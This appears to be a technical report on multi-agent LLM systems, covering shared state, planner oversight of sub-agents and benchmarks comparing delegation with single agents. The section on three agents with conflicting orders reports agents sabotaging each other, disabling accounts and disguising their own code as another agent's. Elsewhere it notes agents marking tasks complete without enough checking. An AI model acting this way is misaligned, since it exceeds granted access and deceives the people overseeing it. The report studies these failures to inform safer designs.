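| Tool that shows the changes | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 1,079,000 |
| Concord | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 503,000 |
| Files that never changed | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 285,000 |

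The alert often failed because the agent didn't act on it. With GLM 5.2, agents that reread the file after an alert were right in 17 of 18 cases, while those that didn't were right in 6 of 22. A harness that can't edit the context could get much of the benefit by requiring a reread after each alert.

Concord used fewer tokens than the other methods that had to cope with a change. Its savings in price may be smaller than its savings in tokens, because editing an early tool result invalidates the prompt cache from that point on.

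The test involved one agent, a scripted change and local files, and Concord detected only changes made through a particular editing tool. Concord also doesn't correct conclusions that an agent has already drawn from a stale result. This is a serious limit for planners, which get most of their information from reports. If a sub-agent reads the outdated minimum of 100 and reports that an order doesn't qualify for free shipping, correcting the sub-agent's context doesn't correct the conclusion in the planner's context. If reports listed the files and versions behind each conclusion, the planner could at least check them.

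### A shared browser session

A browser session is harder to share than a file. Suppose the browser agent is halfway through Harbour Cycles' booking form when the planner sends a second agent to check the shop's winter prices in another tab of the same browser. The second agent changes the date to one in winter, and the site updates the form in both tabs. The first agent still has 14 July in its context, so it reports a winter price as the July price.

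Separate browser profiles prevent this as long as both agents are only reading pages. They work less well once the agents log in, because both profiles may share the same account and basket on the shop's server, and some sites end the first session when a second one begins. Browsers also have no equivalent of Git for merging the agents' work at the end, such as combining two half-filled forms into a complete one.

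A lock works better for a browser than for a set of files. One agent can keep a session until its sub-task is over, and others can usually open their own. The lock should last longer than the slowest model call, for the reason Parakhin found. If it expires early, the next agent should look at the page before acting, because the previous agent may have left a form open or a box ticked. If only one login is possible, the planner can give it to a single browser agent and have the others send their requests to that agent.

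The harness can notify an agent that another agent has acted on its tab, but it doesn't receive notice of changes on the shop's server, such as a price rise or a bike selling out. The browser agent therefore has to do its own version check by rereading the date, extras and price just before it reports or submits anything. TEA's environment registry partly supports this by letting an agent request an environment's current state instead of relying on its context.

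An agent can undo some mistakes by unticking a box or emptying a basket, but cancelling a confirmed booking may cost money. It therefore makes sense to apply CoAgent's rule for irreversible actions and delay the confirmation until all the work it depends on is finished. None of CoAgent's test cases involved a browser session, so this extension of its design is reasonable but untested.

### Ten to eighty agents in one repository

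In August 2026, Anthropic tested how larger groups of agents share a codebase. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy browser game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes as pull requests, which the group could merge into the main version.

Some groups of agents were told to form teams. Others got a list of teams to form, such as programmers, artists and testers. In a third version, one agent was the chief executive and the rest had to take assignments from it. How the groups were organized made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran too fast for people to play, and their interfaces were impossible to understand.

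The choice of model mattered much more. In groups of 80, agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them. They often abandoned their changes after conflicts. Agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents on Claude Sonnet 5 merged most of their changes while regularly editing files that other agents had written.

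Agents running on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their branch (a separate line of work in the repository) "mvp-game-loop". A harness can prevent such clashes by assigning the branch names.

The chief executive result is weak evidence against planners. The other agents had instructions to obey the chief executive, but it didn't start them, set their permissions or control what they could merge. A planner in a typical harness can do at least some of these things.

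### Three agents with conflicting orders

In Anthropic's other experiment, three copies of the same model had tasks that couldn't all succeed. Each was told to rewrite a program on a shared server in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Over four hours, the agents saw their work disappear and soon assumed that someone was sabotaging it. They responded by stopping each other's programs, disabling each other's accounts and disguising their own code as another agent's.

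How the conflict ended depended on the model. In 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. When agents reached a truce, they typically removed their hostile code, explained the conflicting orders and asked for a human to decide.

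None of the remedies for stale views would have solved this. With locks, the three agents would have rewritten the program in turn, and only the last version would have remained. That outcome is serialisable, but two of the three users would still have the wrong language. Lyu and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee, which assumes that the tasks can succeed in any order.

Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, because an agent needs administrator rights to disable another agent's account but seldom needs them to rewrite a program. A planner is also better placed than these agents were, because it writes all the briefs and can check them for contradictions before starting any sub-agents. Each brief can tell the sub-agent to stop and report if something else keeps changing its work.

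## How does the planner notice that a sub-task is going wrong and correct it?

A planner that reads only final reports can't help a sub-agent while it works. Suppose the researcher in the bicycle shop example opens a competitor's price list at step 3 and mistakes the half-day price of $25 for the day rate, which is $45. It finishes at step 15 and reports a day rate of $25. The planner hasn't seen the page, so it copies the figure into the analyser's brief. Although no agent makes another mistake, the analyser concludes that the owner charges too much, and the planner recommends a price cut.

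*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) calls it error amplification when agents accept an earlier factual error as an assumption and act on it. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the error can stay local if the planner compares sub-agents' reports with independent evidence, but it becomes global if the planner passes the same false premise to every sub-agent.

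In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and find the earliest mistake that led to each failure. The median mistake came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between mistake and symptom was 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, that would put the mistake at about step 9 and the symptom about 33 steps later. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers dated the symptom to the point where the wrong output became final or the run ended.

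Agents often had the information they needed to catch the mistake. In 72% of the runs, a tool result or message contradicted the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out most of the runs in which an agent caught and fixed a mistake. This makes the figures good evidence of how errors go uncorrected, but not of how often checks work.

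### Magentic-One's ledgers

Microsoft's Magentic-One, from November 2024, was an early system whose planner looked for trouble during the work. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe a planner that directs four other agents, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The planner keeps a task ledger, with the facts and the plan, and a progress ledger, with its assessment of the current round. It works like this:

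1. The planner fills in the task ledger with the facts it has, the facts to look up, the facts to work out and some educated guesses.
2. It reads the descriptions of the other agents and writes a plan that assigns steps to them.
3. In each round, it answers five questions in the progress ledger. Is the request complete? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which agent should act next, and with what instruction?
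4. If the request is complete, the planner reviews the whole record and writes the answer.
5. If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the planner adds one to a stall counter. As long as the counter is no higher than 2, it sends the next instruction and goes back to step 3.
6. If the counter goes above 2, the planner considers what went wrong and what it has learned, and then revises the task ledger and the plan. All the agents clear their contexts, and the work resumes at step 3.

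The browsing agent carries out only one action per instruction, such as a click or a search, so the planner sees the result of almost every action and can notice problems early. But working this way is slow and expensive. Most tasks took dozens of model calls, and a task could cost several dollars and take tens of minutes.

When Fourney and colleagues replaced Magentic-One's planner with a simpler one that only chose which agent acted next, performance on GAIA's validation questions fell by 31%. The simpler planner also lacked ledgers, a plan, loop detection and explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how much replanning contributed. Even with the stall counter, the most common problem in Magentic-One's logs was agents repeating unproductive actions, followed by marking tasks as complete without enough checking.

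A stall counter also can't catch the $25 price, because a plausible report looks like progress. If the planner records the price as a verified fact, the price stays in the task ledger after the agents clear their contexts. At least 29 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied came from Magentic-One, and replanning didn't remove the original error in any of them.

Later systems kept the ledgers but changed how they use them. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), Magentic-One's successor, the planner needs the user's approval for a new plan. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a tax system in which ordinary code manages the ledgers. The code retries a sub-task if the output is late or incomplete, or if it fails validation, and marks the case as failed after a set number of retries. The planner needs no model calls for this, but it works only because the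 order of the sub-tasks is known in advance.

### Replacing a sub-agent

In *AOrchestra*, when a sub-agent stops, the planner receives a summary, any files the sub-agent produced and, if the work failed, error messages or logs. The planner corrects a failed sub-task by creating another sub-agent, and it can change the brief, tools or model for the new attempt. A new sub-agent helps when the old one's context is full of failed attempts, but the planner has to wait until the old one stops.

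*PANDA* (2026) describes a planner that may revise its plan after each sub-task while keeping completed work fixed. This avoids repeating good work, but it would also preserve the false price, since the researcher completed its sub-task. PANDA can also send the same sub-task to several agents and accept the first successful response. That protects against an agent that crashes, but the first response may be less accurate than a later one.

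### Letting a sub-agent ask for changes

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, from October 2026, describes PORCHESTRA, in which a sub-agent can pause at any step and ask the planner to change its assignment. The planner starts each sub-agent with a configuration

Φ = (g, C, Ω, B)

where g is the goal, C the context, Ω the set of tools and B the step budget. At each step, the sub-agent either uses a tool from Ω or contacts the planner. It can submit its result, ask for a revision or stop. The message gives its current status, a specific request and the tool results that support the request. The planner can then change any part of Φ, end the sub-agent, start a different one or finish the whole task. If it revises Φ, the sub-agent sees the change as a new entry in its history and continues with its earlier work intact.

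One task in the paper was to find the 2020 population of Greenland as listed on Wikipedia on 1 January 2021. The sub-agent had a search tool and a page reader, but these kept returning more recent figures, so it asked for access to old versions of the page. The planner gave it a tool for running code, an example of how to request old versions from Wikipedia, and 15 steps. The sub-agent found the figure, 56,081, in its next action.

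### How late is a planner that has to wait?

The paper argues mathematically that a planner that can act only between sub-agents will usually act too late. Suppose a sub-agent runs for H steps and a problem arises at time τ. If the planner has to wait for the end of the run, the delay is D = H − τ. If the problem is equally likely to arise at any point, D is equally likely to take any value between 0 and H, so the chance that the planner acts within δ steps is δ/H (or 1, if δ is larger than H). If a sub-agent needs at least H_min steps to do coherent work, then

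Pr(D ≤ δ) ≤ min(1, δ/H_min)

For example, if a problem can be fixed only within 5 steps and each run lasts at least 40, the planner has at most a 12.5% chance of acting in time. In a 40-step run, the average delay is 20 steps.

The bound depends on three assumptions. The first is that the sub-agent always continues to the end of its run. A sub-agent that noticed a missing tool could stop and report at once, which would remove most of the delay but lose its unfinished context. The second is that problems arise evenly over the run. If they come early, as the mistakes in Wang and colleagues' sample did, waiting for the run to end is even worse. In a 40-step run where every problem arose in the first 20 steps, the planner would have no chance of acting within 5 steps of a problem. The third is that the window for recovery is fixed, but a wrong search term may be easy to fix at any time, and a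 sent email may be impossible to fix at all.

The bound does not show how quickly PORCHESTRA's own sub-agents notice a problem. In the Greenland example, the sub-agent lacked a suitable tool from the start but didn't ask for one until its 27th recorded action. The default budget was 30 steps, so a planner that waited until the steps ran out would have learned of the problem only slightly later.

The researchers also tested the delay by removing a tool at a random point during the work. PORCHESTRA recovered in 92% of cases, after an average of 1.67 steps. When the planner checked in at fixed intervals, shorter intervals worked better, but they cost more and could disrupt other work. However, a missing tool is easier to notice than a misread price, which gives the sub-agent no reason to ask for help.

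### What the extra communication achieves

The researchers compared PORCHESTRA with single agents and other systems that delegate tasks on GAIA's validation questions, 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and GAIA2. For GAIA2, they used 128 scenarios in simulated apps such as email and calendars, where messages and other events can change the task while the agent works.

The table lists PORCHESTRA's success rate, then the best competing system and its rate. One competing system, MAS², revises its workflow when a preset condition occurs, such as a code execution error.

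| Sub-agents' model | GAIA | GAIA2 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.5% (ReAct, 63.6%) | 47.7% (AOrchestra, 39.8%) | 71% (mini-SWE-agent, 70%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.2% (AOrchestra, 76.4%) | 53.9% (ReAct, 46.9%) | 77% (AOrchestra, 76%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.6% (AOrchestra, 75.2%) | 55.5% (ReAct, 44.5%) | 79% (MAS², 78%) |

The paper's headline gain of 9.1% is the average of these nine relative improvements. They average about 20% on GAIA2, 6% on GAIA and 1.3% on SWE-bench Verified, where PORCHESTRA solved one more task out of 100 with each model. The results are therefore good evidence that PORCHESTRA helps with tasks that change while the agent works, but weak evidence that it helps with software repair. The comparison with ReAct is also biased towards PORCHESTRA in the two DeepSeek rows, because all the delegating systems used Gemini 3 Flash as the planner,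 while ReAct ran on DeepSeek alone.

On GAIA2, the researchers also blocked one kind of revision at a time. Success fell by 10.2 points when the planner couldn't change the goal, 7.8 for the context, 7.1 for the tools and 6.3 for the budget. More steps alone would therefore not have produced most of the gain.

PORCHESTRA's conversations with the planner saved more money than they cost. With DeepSeek-V3.2 sub-agents, a GAIA question cost about 8 cents, compared with 9 cents for AOrchestra, even though communication made up about a third of PORCHESTRA's cost. On GAIA2, a task cost about 10 cents, compared with 17. PORCHESTRA runs only one sub-agent at a time, so these figures don't cover a planner that receives requests from several sub-agents at once.

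### Using requests to train the planner

A request for a revision can show that the planner's original brief was poor. In one training task, the planner had to find the postal code with the lowest property crime rate. It already had the figures for 18 postal codes and sent a sub-agent to look up the other 12, but left the 18 figures out of the brief. The sub-agent couldn't identify the lowest rate overall, so it asked for the missing figures. The task succeeded, so a reward based only on success would have given the poor brief the same credit as a good one.

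PORCHESTRA's training method, On-Policy Orchestration Distillation (OPOD), turns such requests into hints. A model reads the planner's decision, what the sub-agent did next and the request. If the planner could have done better with the information it had at the time, the model writes a short corrective hint, such as a note to include the earlier crime figures in the brief. It writes no hint if the sub-agent asked for a revision because the user had changed the task, since the planner wasn't at fault.

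Training then minimises

loss = −R · Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + λ · Σ D_KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π⁺(· | sₜ, hₜ) )

In the first part, R is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the planner takes action aₜ in situation sₜ. Minimising this part makes the decisions in successful runs more likely. The second part covers only decisions with a hint hₜ. D_KL measures how far the planner's action probabilities are from π⁺, the probabilities of a frozen copy of the planner that is given the hint. Minimising this part trains the planner to act as if it had been given the hint too. The weight λ was 1 in the main tests.

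The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, as a planner for DeepSeek-V4-Flash sub-agents:

| Training | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 29.7% |
| Imitating a stronger planner | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Imitation, then successful decisions only | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Imitation, then hints only | 75.8% | 46.1% |
| Imitation, then both (OPOD) | 77.9% | 49.2% |

Adding hints to successful decisions raised the scores by 1.8 and 3.1 points, but imitation contributed much more on GAIA2. The trained planner matched the larger Gemini 3 Flash on GAIA, where Gemini scored 77.6% with the same sub-agents, but fell short of Gemini's 55.5% on GAIA2.

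### Which failures are most common?

The right correction depends on what went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 recorded runs into 14 types, which fall into three groups:

- **System design**, about 44% of failures. Agents repeat steps, disobey the task's specification or don't recognise when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents**, about 32%. An agent ignores another's input, fails to ask for clarification or acts differently from its own stated reasoning.
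- **Verification**, about 24%. Agents stop too early, check too little or check incorrectly.

A check can also catch an error that began in another group, so these shares don't show how many failures a better check would prevent. Cemri and colleagues found that many systems' checks were superficial, for example testing whether code compiled but not whether it did what the user wanted. In one of their tests, adding a check against the high-level objective improved task success by 15.6%.

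*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which studies agents with private information, argues that lost conversation history and conversation resets depend on a shared process, so they are less relevant when each agent has its own context. Failing to ask for clarification becomes more serious, because the lead agent can't see what the others know.

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) separated errors in planning from errors in carrying out the plan, using 104 tasks on live websites. Even with high-level plans based on human experts' annotations, the small model GPT-5 nano completed every part of the plan in only 38.5% of tasks and succeeded in 36.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 17.3%.

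Most of the problems therefore occurred during execution. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of the web addresses it tried to open directly didn't exist. All three models were small and inexpensive and read pages as text, so stronger models might fail less often or in other ways.

A planner that rewrites the plan after every failure may replace a good plan when the browser agent has only clicked the wrong button. Still, when the agent wrote its own plans, one round of replanning substantially increased the share of tasks it completed. The new plans were less like the human plans but easier to carry out, probably because the agent had by then seen how the website worked.

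If the plan is bad, retrying from an earlier point repeats it. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### Checking a report before using it

A planner can check a report in several ways. Simple code can confirm that a price is a number and that every field has a value, but $25 would pass both tests even if it were the wrong price. A separate model can compare the report with the page it came from. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), the planner can add or remove sub-tasks, but a separate evaluator decides whether each one has succeeded, so the planner can't approve a weak result just to move on. An agent can also return to the source. For the bicycle shop, it could enter a full day in the competitor's booking form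 and see whether the total was $25.

Wang and colleagues concluded that independent judges, fresh checks against the environment and acceptance criteria fixed at the start could have caught most of the errors they found. They based this on the records and didn't rerun the tasks with these measures in place.

A chain of agents can make weak evidence look strong if none of them checks it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting task in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any substantial evidence. In another case, agents criticised each other's forecasts, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

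A checker is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the sub-agent. Suppose 20 of a sub-agent's 100 reports are wrong. A checker that catches 90% of errors misses two of them. But if it shares the sub-agent's mistake in ten of the 20, it misses those ten and one of the other ten, so 11 wrong reports get through. A checker may also reject correct reports, and if it rejects 10% of the 80 correct ones, the planner repeats eight sub-tasks unnecessarily.

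A checker is likely to repeat a sub-agent's mistakes if it runs on the same model or reads the sub-agent's reasoning before making its own assessment. In the web-agent study, GPT-5 nano both carried out the tasks and judged whether they had succeeded, although Aghzal and colleagues checked some of its judgements by hand. Changing the model doesn't help if the source is misleading. If the competitor's page lists only "from $25", two different models may both report that as the day rate. The booking form is a better check because it provides new evidence.

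The planner can focus on rechecking the facts that could change the answer, since checking everything twice would take a lot of computation. If one low price is the only reason to recommend a price cut, the planner should check that price first.

When two reports conflict, the planner also needs the evidence behind each one. *OrchestraBench* (2026) cites an experiment on GPQA Diamond science questions in which at least one agent was right 95.5% of the time, but the combined system was right only 87.4% of the time. A better planner might not close the whole gap, because an agent can guess a multiple-choice answer correctly without having evidence that would persuade the planner. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends preserving disagreements and checking the evidence, with human review when the stakes are high. If the planner can't tell which of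 two prices is right, it can give the bicycle shop's owner both, with a link to each source.

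## When does delegation do better than a single agent?

Delegation does best when a task splits into parts that don't depend on each other, and when an agent working alone would run out of steps or fill its context. On most other tasks researchers have tested, a single agent does about as well for less money. How much they differ depends heavily on how researchers set up the comparison.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

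A fair test gives the single agent and the multi-agent system the same model, tools and budget in tokens or money. Many published comparisons don't meet all of these conditions. AgentOrchestra's ablation added new tools along with each new agent, and the system behind Anthropic's 90.2% gain probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent it beat.

The tools are fairly easy to match. The single agent should get every tool that any sub-agent has, even if the long list makes it choose badly, because giving each agent a shorter list is one of the benefits delegation is supposed to bring.

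It is harder to give a single agent and a delegating system equal budgets. If every agent gets 100 steps, a planner with four sub-agents has 500 steps in total, while the single agent has 100. Matching total tokens removes this advantage but may leave each sub-agent too few tokens to finish its work. Matching total spending comes closest to what a buyer cares about, and it accounts for the savings from prompt caching and cheap sub-agents.

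A comparison with unequal budgets can still be useful if it includes what each system cost. Readers can then consider how a single agent would do with the same money, for example by thinking for longer or trying again. The harness and the instructions also matter, because a better prompt can raise a score even when delegation doesn't help.

### MS-Eval: office tasks with and without sub-agents

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation on 166 office tasks in eight settings, such as managing university courses, querying a company's data warehouse and running an online shop. In one task, the agent reads a guide to literature surveys, finds five research papers on language models, and makes a spreadsheet and a slide deck about them.

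The researchers annotated the tasks with ideal plans specifying when to start sub-agents, which types to use and what each should do. In the plan for the literature survey, two sub-agents first look at the guide and the available papers, then five read one paper each, then one writes the spreadsheet while another makes the slides. The annotators judged that 89 of the tasks needed delegation and that the planner could handle the other 77 efficiently by itself.

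Reading divides among more sub-agents than writing does. The 22 tasks that needed sub-agents only for reading needed an average of 8.6, compared with 2.3 for the 23 tasks that needed them only for writing. The other 44 tasks needed sub-agents for both, and the reading sub-agents usually went first.

Ding and colleagues ran everything in Kimi Code, an open-source harness from Moonshot. The planner had the same basic tools as the single agent, plus two for starting sub-agents. It also received rules on when to delegate, profiles of the sub-agents and some worked examples. They compared four designs:

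- **General:** the planner decides when to use three all-purpose sub-agents, one for planning, one for reading and one for writing.
- **Specialised:** four readers cover academic papers, company data, financial markets and websites. Two writers handle office documents and outside services such as Google Calendar. The planning sub-agent stays.
- **Plan-first:** the sub-agents are the general ones, but the planner must call the planning sub-agent before doing anything else.
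- **Ideal:** the planner uses the general sub-agents and must follow the annotators' plan.

### Measuring over-delegation and under-delegation

Two rates describe whether a planner delegates at the right times:

over-delegation rate = tasks delegated without need / all tasks that didn't need delegation

under-delegation rate = tasks not delegated despite the need / all tasks that needed delegation

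GPT-5.6 Sol used sub-agents on 72 of the 77 tasks that the annotators thought it could do alone, an over-delegation rate of 93.5%. Calling only the planning sub-agent doesn't count as delegation.

A utility index then compares the planner system with the single agent. For the success rate, the index is

U = planner system / (planner system + single agent)

For cost and critical steps, where lower is better, the numerator is the single agent's figure instead. A tie gives 50%, and anything higher favours delegation. The index makes large differences look small, so it helps to convert it back into a ratio. The planner system's cost divided by the single agent's is (1 − U)/U, where U is the cost index. The ideal design had a cost index of 23.6%, so it cost 0.764/0.236, or about 3.2 times as much as the single agent.

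Ding and colleagues tested all four designs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows the results after the same conversion. A figure of 1 means the design tied with the single agent.

| Design | Over-delegation | Under-delegation | Success rate | Critical steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 9.0% | 52.8% | 0.95 | 1.04 | 2.2 |
| Specialised | 57.1% | 16.8% | 1.02 | 1.08 | 2.0 |
| Plan-first | 61.0% | 15.7% | 0.92 | 1.38 | 2.4 |
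| Ideal | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3.2 |

Specialised sub-agents did best of the three practical designs, but they only matched the single agent's success rate and cost twice as much. None of the three reduced the number of critical steps. The ideal design reduced it by about 13% but solved no more tasks than the single agent. With this model, better decisions about when to delegate would have made the work faster and more expensive, but would not have raised the success rate.

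These ratios cover only the tasks on which each planner delegated, and the last two columns cover only the ones it completed. The general design delegated on 49 tasks and plan-first on 122, so small differences between the rows may come from their different mixes of tasks.

### Results for eight models

Ding and colleagues then ran the specialised design with eight models. "Gained" is the number of tasks the model solved only with sub-agents available, and "lost" is the number it solved only as a single agent.

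| Model | Over-delegation | Under-delegation | Gained | Lost | Critical steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | 26 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 59.7% | 15.7% | 20 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | 16 | 9 | 0.90 | 1.47 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% | 26 | 20 | 1.34 | 1.66 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 50.6% | 26.9% | 7 | 5 | 0.85 | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.1% | 16.8% | 11 | 11 | 1.08 | 2.02 |
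| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | 15 | 22 | 1.14 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | 9 | 45 | 1.27 | 2.65 |

The two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved fewer tasks with sub-agents and cost more. Five of the six open models solved more tasks with sub-agents, and the sixth solved the same number. Several of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. If sub-agents made no difference, a split at least as uneven as Claude's 15 to 22 would occur about one time in three. Only the gains for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max and the loss for GPT-5.6 Sol are clearly too large to be due to chance.

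With sub-agents, Qwen3.8-Max solved 17 more of the 166 tasks and cost about $1.00 more per task, or roughly $10 per extra success. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 36 fewer tasks and cost $4.20 more per task. Kimi K3 cost $0.40 less per task.

Ding and colleagues also rank the models with a combined index, which multiplies the average of the three utilities by a score for how closely the planner followed the ideal plan. GLM-5.3 comes first with 24.6%. Kimi K3, the only model that improved on all three measures, comes fourth because it skipped half the delegation the annotators wanted. The separate results are more useful than the index for choosing a model.

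### Where the gains and losses came from

The researchers compared each run with the single agent's run on the same task, which gave 1,328 pairs across the eight models:

| Result with sub-agents available | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Succeeded where the single agent failed | 130 |
| Both succeeded, with fewer critical steps or a lower cost | 495 |
| Failed where the single agent succeeded | 124 |
| Both succeeded, with a higher cost and no saving in steps | 349 |
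| Both failed | 230 |

They class the first two rows as beneficial (625 pairs) and the rest as adverse (703). This definition of beneficial is generous, since it would include a run that saved one step but cost three times as much.

In 305 of the beneficial pairs and 254 of the adverse ones, the planner never started a sub-agent, so delegation didn't cause these results. The longer instructions may have led the planner to work differently, or the two runs may have varied by chance. These pairs include 89 of Kimi K3's 130 benefits and 24 of the 26 tasks that MiniMax-M3 gained. In the remaining pairs, harms outnumber benefits by 449 to 320, or by 319 to 291 without GPT-5.6 Sol.

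Sub-agents helped mainly for the reasons developers usually give. Using a sub-agent to keep bulky work out of the planner's context made a successful run cheaper or shorter in 148 pairs. Parallel work did the same in 88 pairs and turned 41 failures into successes. But unnecessary delegation raised the cost of 124 runs that succeeded anyway. More than half of the 124 new failures came from a sub-agent's error that later agents accepted.

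The benefit of delegation depended heavily on the planner in a task that involved collecting enrolment data from course pages and producing a spreadsheet, a slide deck and a Google Sheet. GLM-5.3 used parallel sub-agents to read the pages, then three more in parallel to write the files, and finished in 23 critical steps, compared with 36 alone. GPT-5.6 Sol ran four sub-agents one after another and took 63, compared with 25 alone.

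An assignment that looks sensible can also cancel the gain from delegation. In a literature review, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had five research sub-agents read in parallel, as in the ideal plan, but then gave the writing to a sixth. That sub-agent took 70 steps, more than the 51 the single agent took for the whole job.

GPT-5.6 Sol also failed a task about teaching assistants' workloads because a data analyst agent stopped after a few steps and returned an incomplete summary. The agents that wrote the spreadsheet and the emails relied on that summary. The failed run took 41 critical steps, while the single agent had solved the task in 21.

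### Doubts about the ideal plans and the harness

The annotators wrote the ideal plans to maximise parallel work and keep exploration out of the planner's context, so they assumed the benefits that the study was meant to test. They judged each task from its description, tools and required files, so a single agent may still succeed at a task they marked as needing delegation. "Over-delegation" likewise means delegating where the annotators thought it unnecessary. GLM-5.3 did this on 64.9% of the tasks they marked as not needing delegation and still did better.

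The plans also do much more than divide the work. For example, the plan for the literature survey names the software library to use for each file and lists the checks to make afterwards. The single agent had no such help, yet the ideal design solved no more tasks, which is fairly strong evidence against a large gain in success from delegation. But Ding and colleagues tested this design only with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the smaller models, and only with general sub-agents. A stronger model might benefit more from a good plan.

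The wording of the tasks may have encouraged delegation. The literature survey task includes the note "this is a multi-agent task" and an instruction to have one designated sub-agent write each file. If the 77 tasks that didn't need delegation contain similar notes, GPT-5.6 Sol's 93.5% partly reflects the model following instructions to delegate. The same note would confuse a single agent, which has no sub-agents to designate.

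The limits also favoured delegation. Each agent had its own 100 steps and 128,000-token context window, so a team had much more of both than a single agent. On one task, Kimi K3 working alone hit the 100-step limit, but with sub-agents it finished in 67 critical steps. A single agent with a higher limit might also have finished, though more slowly.

The choice of harness makes comparisons between open and closed models less reliable. Moonshot develops both Kimi Code and Kimi K3, while the closed models' developers have their own harnesses, and GPT-5.6 Sol might delegate better in Codex. The models also ran at their default reasoning settings, which were "medium" for GPT-5.6 Sol and "max" for Kimi K3 and both GLM models. The results are therefore better evidence about how each model behaved in this harness than about closed models in general.

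### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied the type of task much more widely. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: a planner with sub-agents, peers who debate, a planner whose sub-agents can also talk to each other, and independent agents whose answers a program joins.

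The table gives the single agent's average score, and how much higher or lower two of the teams scored relative to it.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Planner with sub-agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (an analyst's research) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
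| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −15% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70% |

Across all the benchmarks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%. That average doesn't show the most important result, the gap between Finance Agent and PlanCraft. To assess a merger, one sub-agent can look at regulation and the news, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations, and none has to wait for the others. To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the item. The planner had one sub-agent look up the recipe, which takes one step, and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third sub-agent did anything useful.

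Peer agents that debated did better than the planner on web research (+9.2%) and WorkBench (+5.6%). The planner did better on Finance Agent, but only by a few points.

Kim and colleagues also propose a threshold: once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tends to lower the score. It comes from a statistical model in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

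where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. However, the estimate of 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Changing that number alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The benchmarks don't all fit the 45% rule either. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored well below 45%, and adding the planner still made results worse. The underlying idea is sound, because a system that already solves most tasks has little room to improve, but 45% is only a rough guide. A developer should first measure the single agent's performance and look at why it fails.

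The researchers gave every system the same tools, instructions and maximum number of steps. They say they also matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as the planner system, with almost the same success rate (46.6% and 46.3%). The planner system therefore apparently used about three times as many tokens, though both systems may have had the same token limit.

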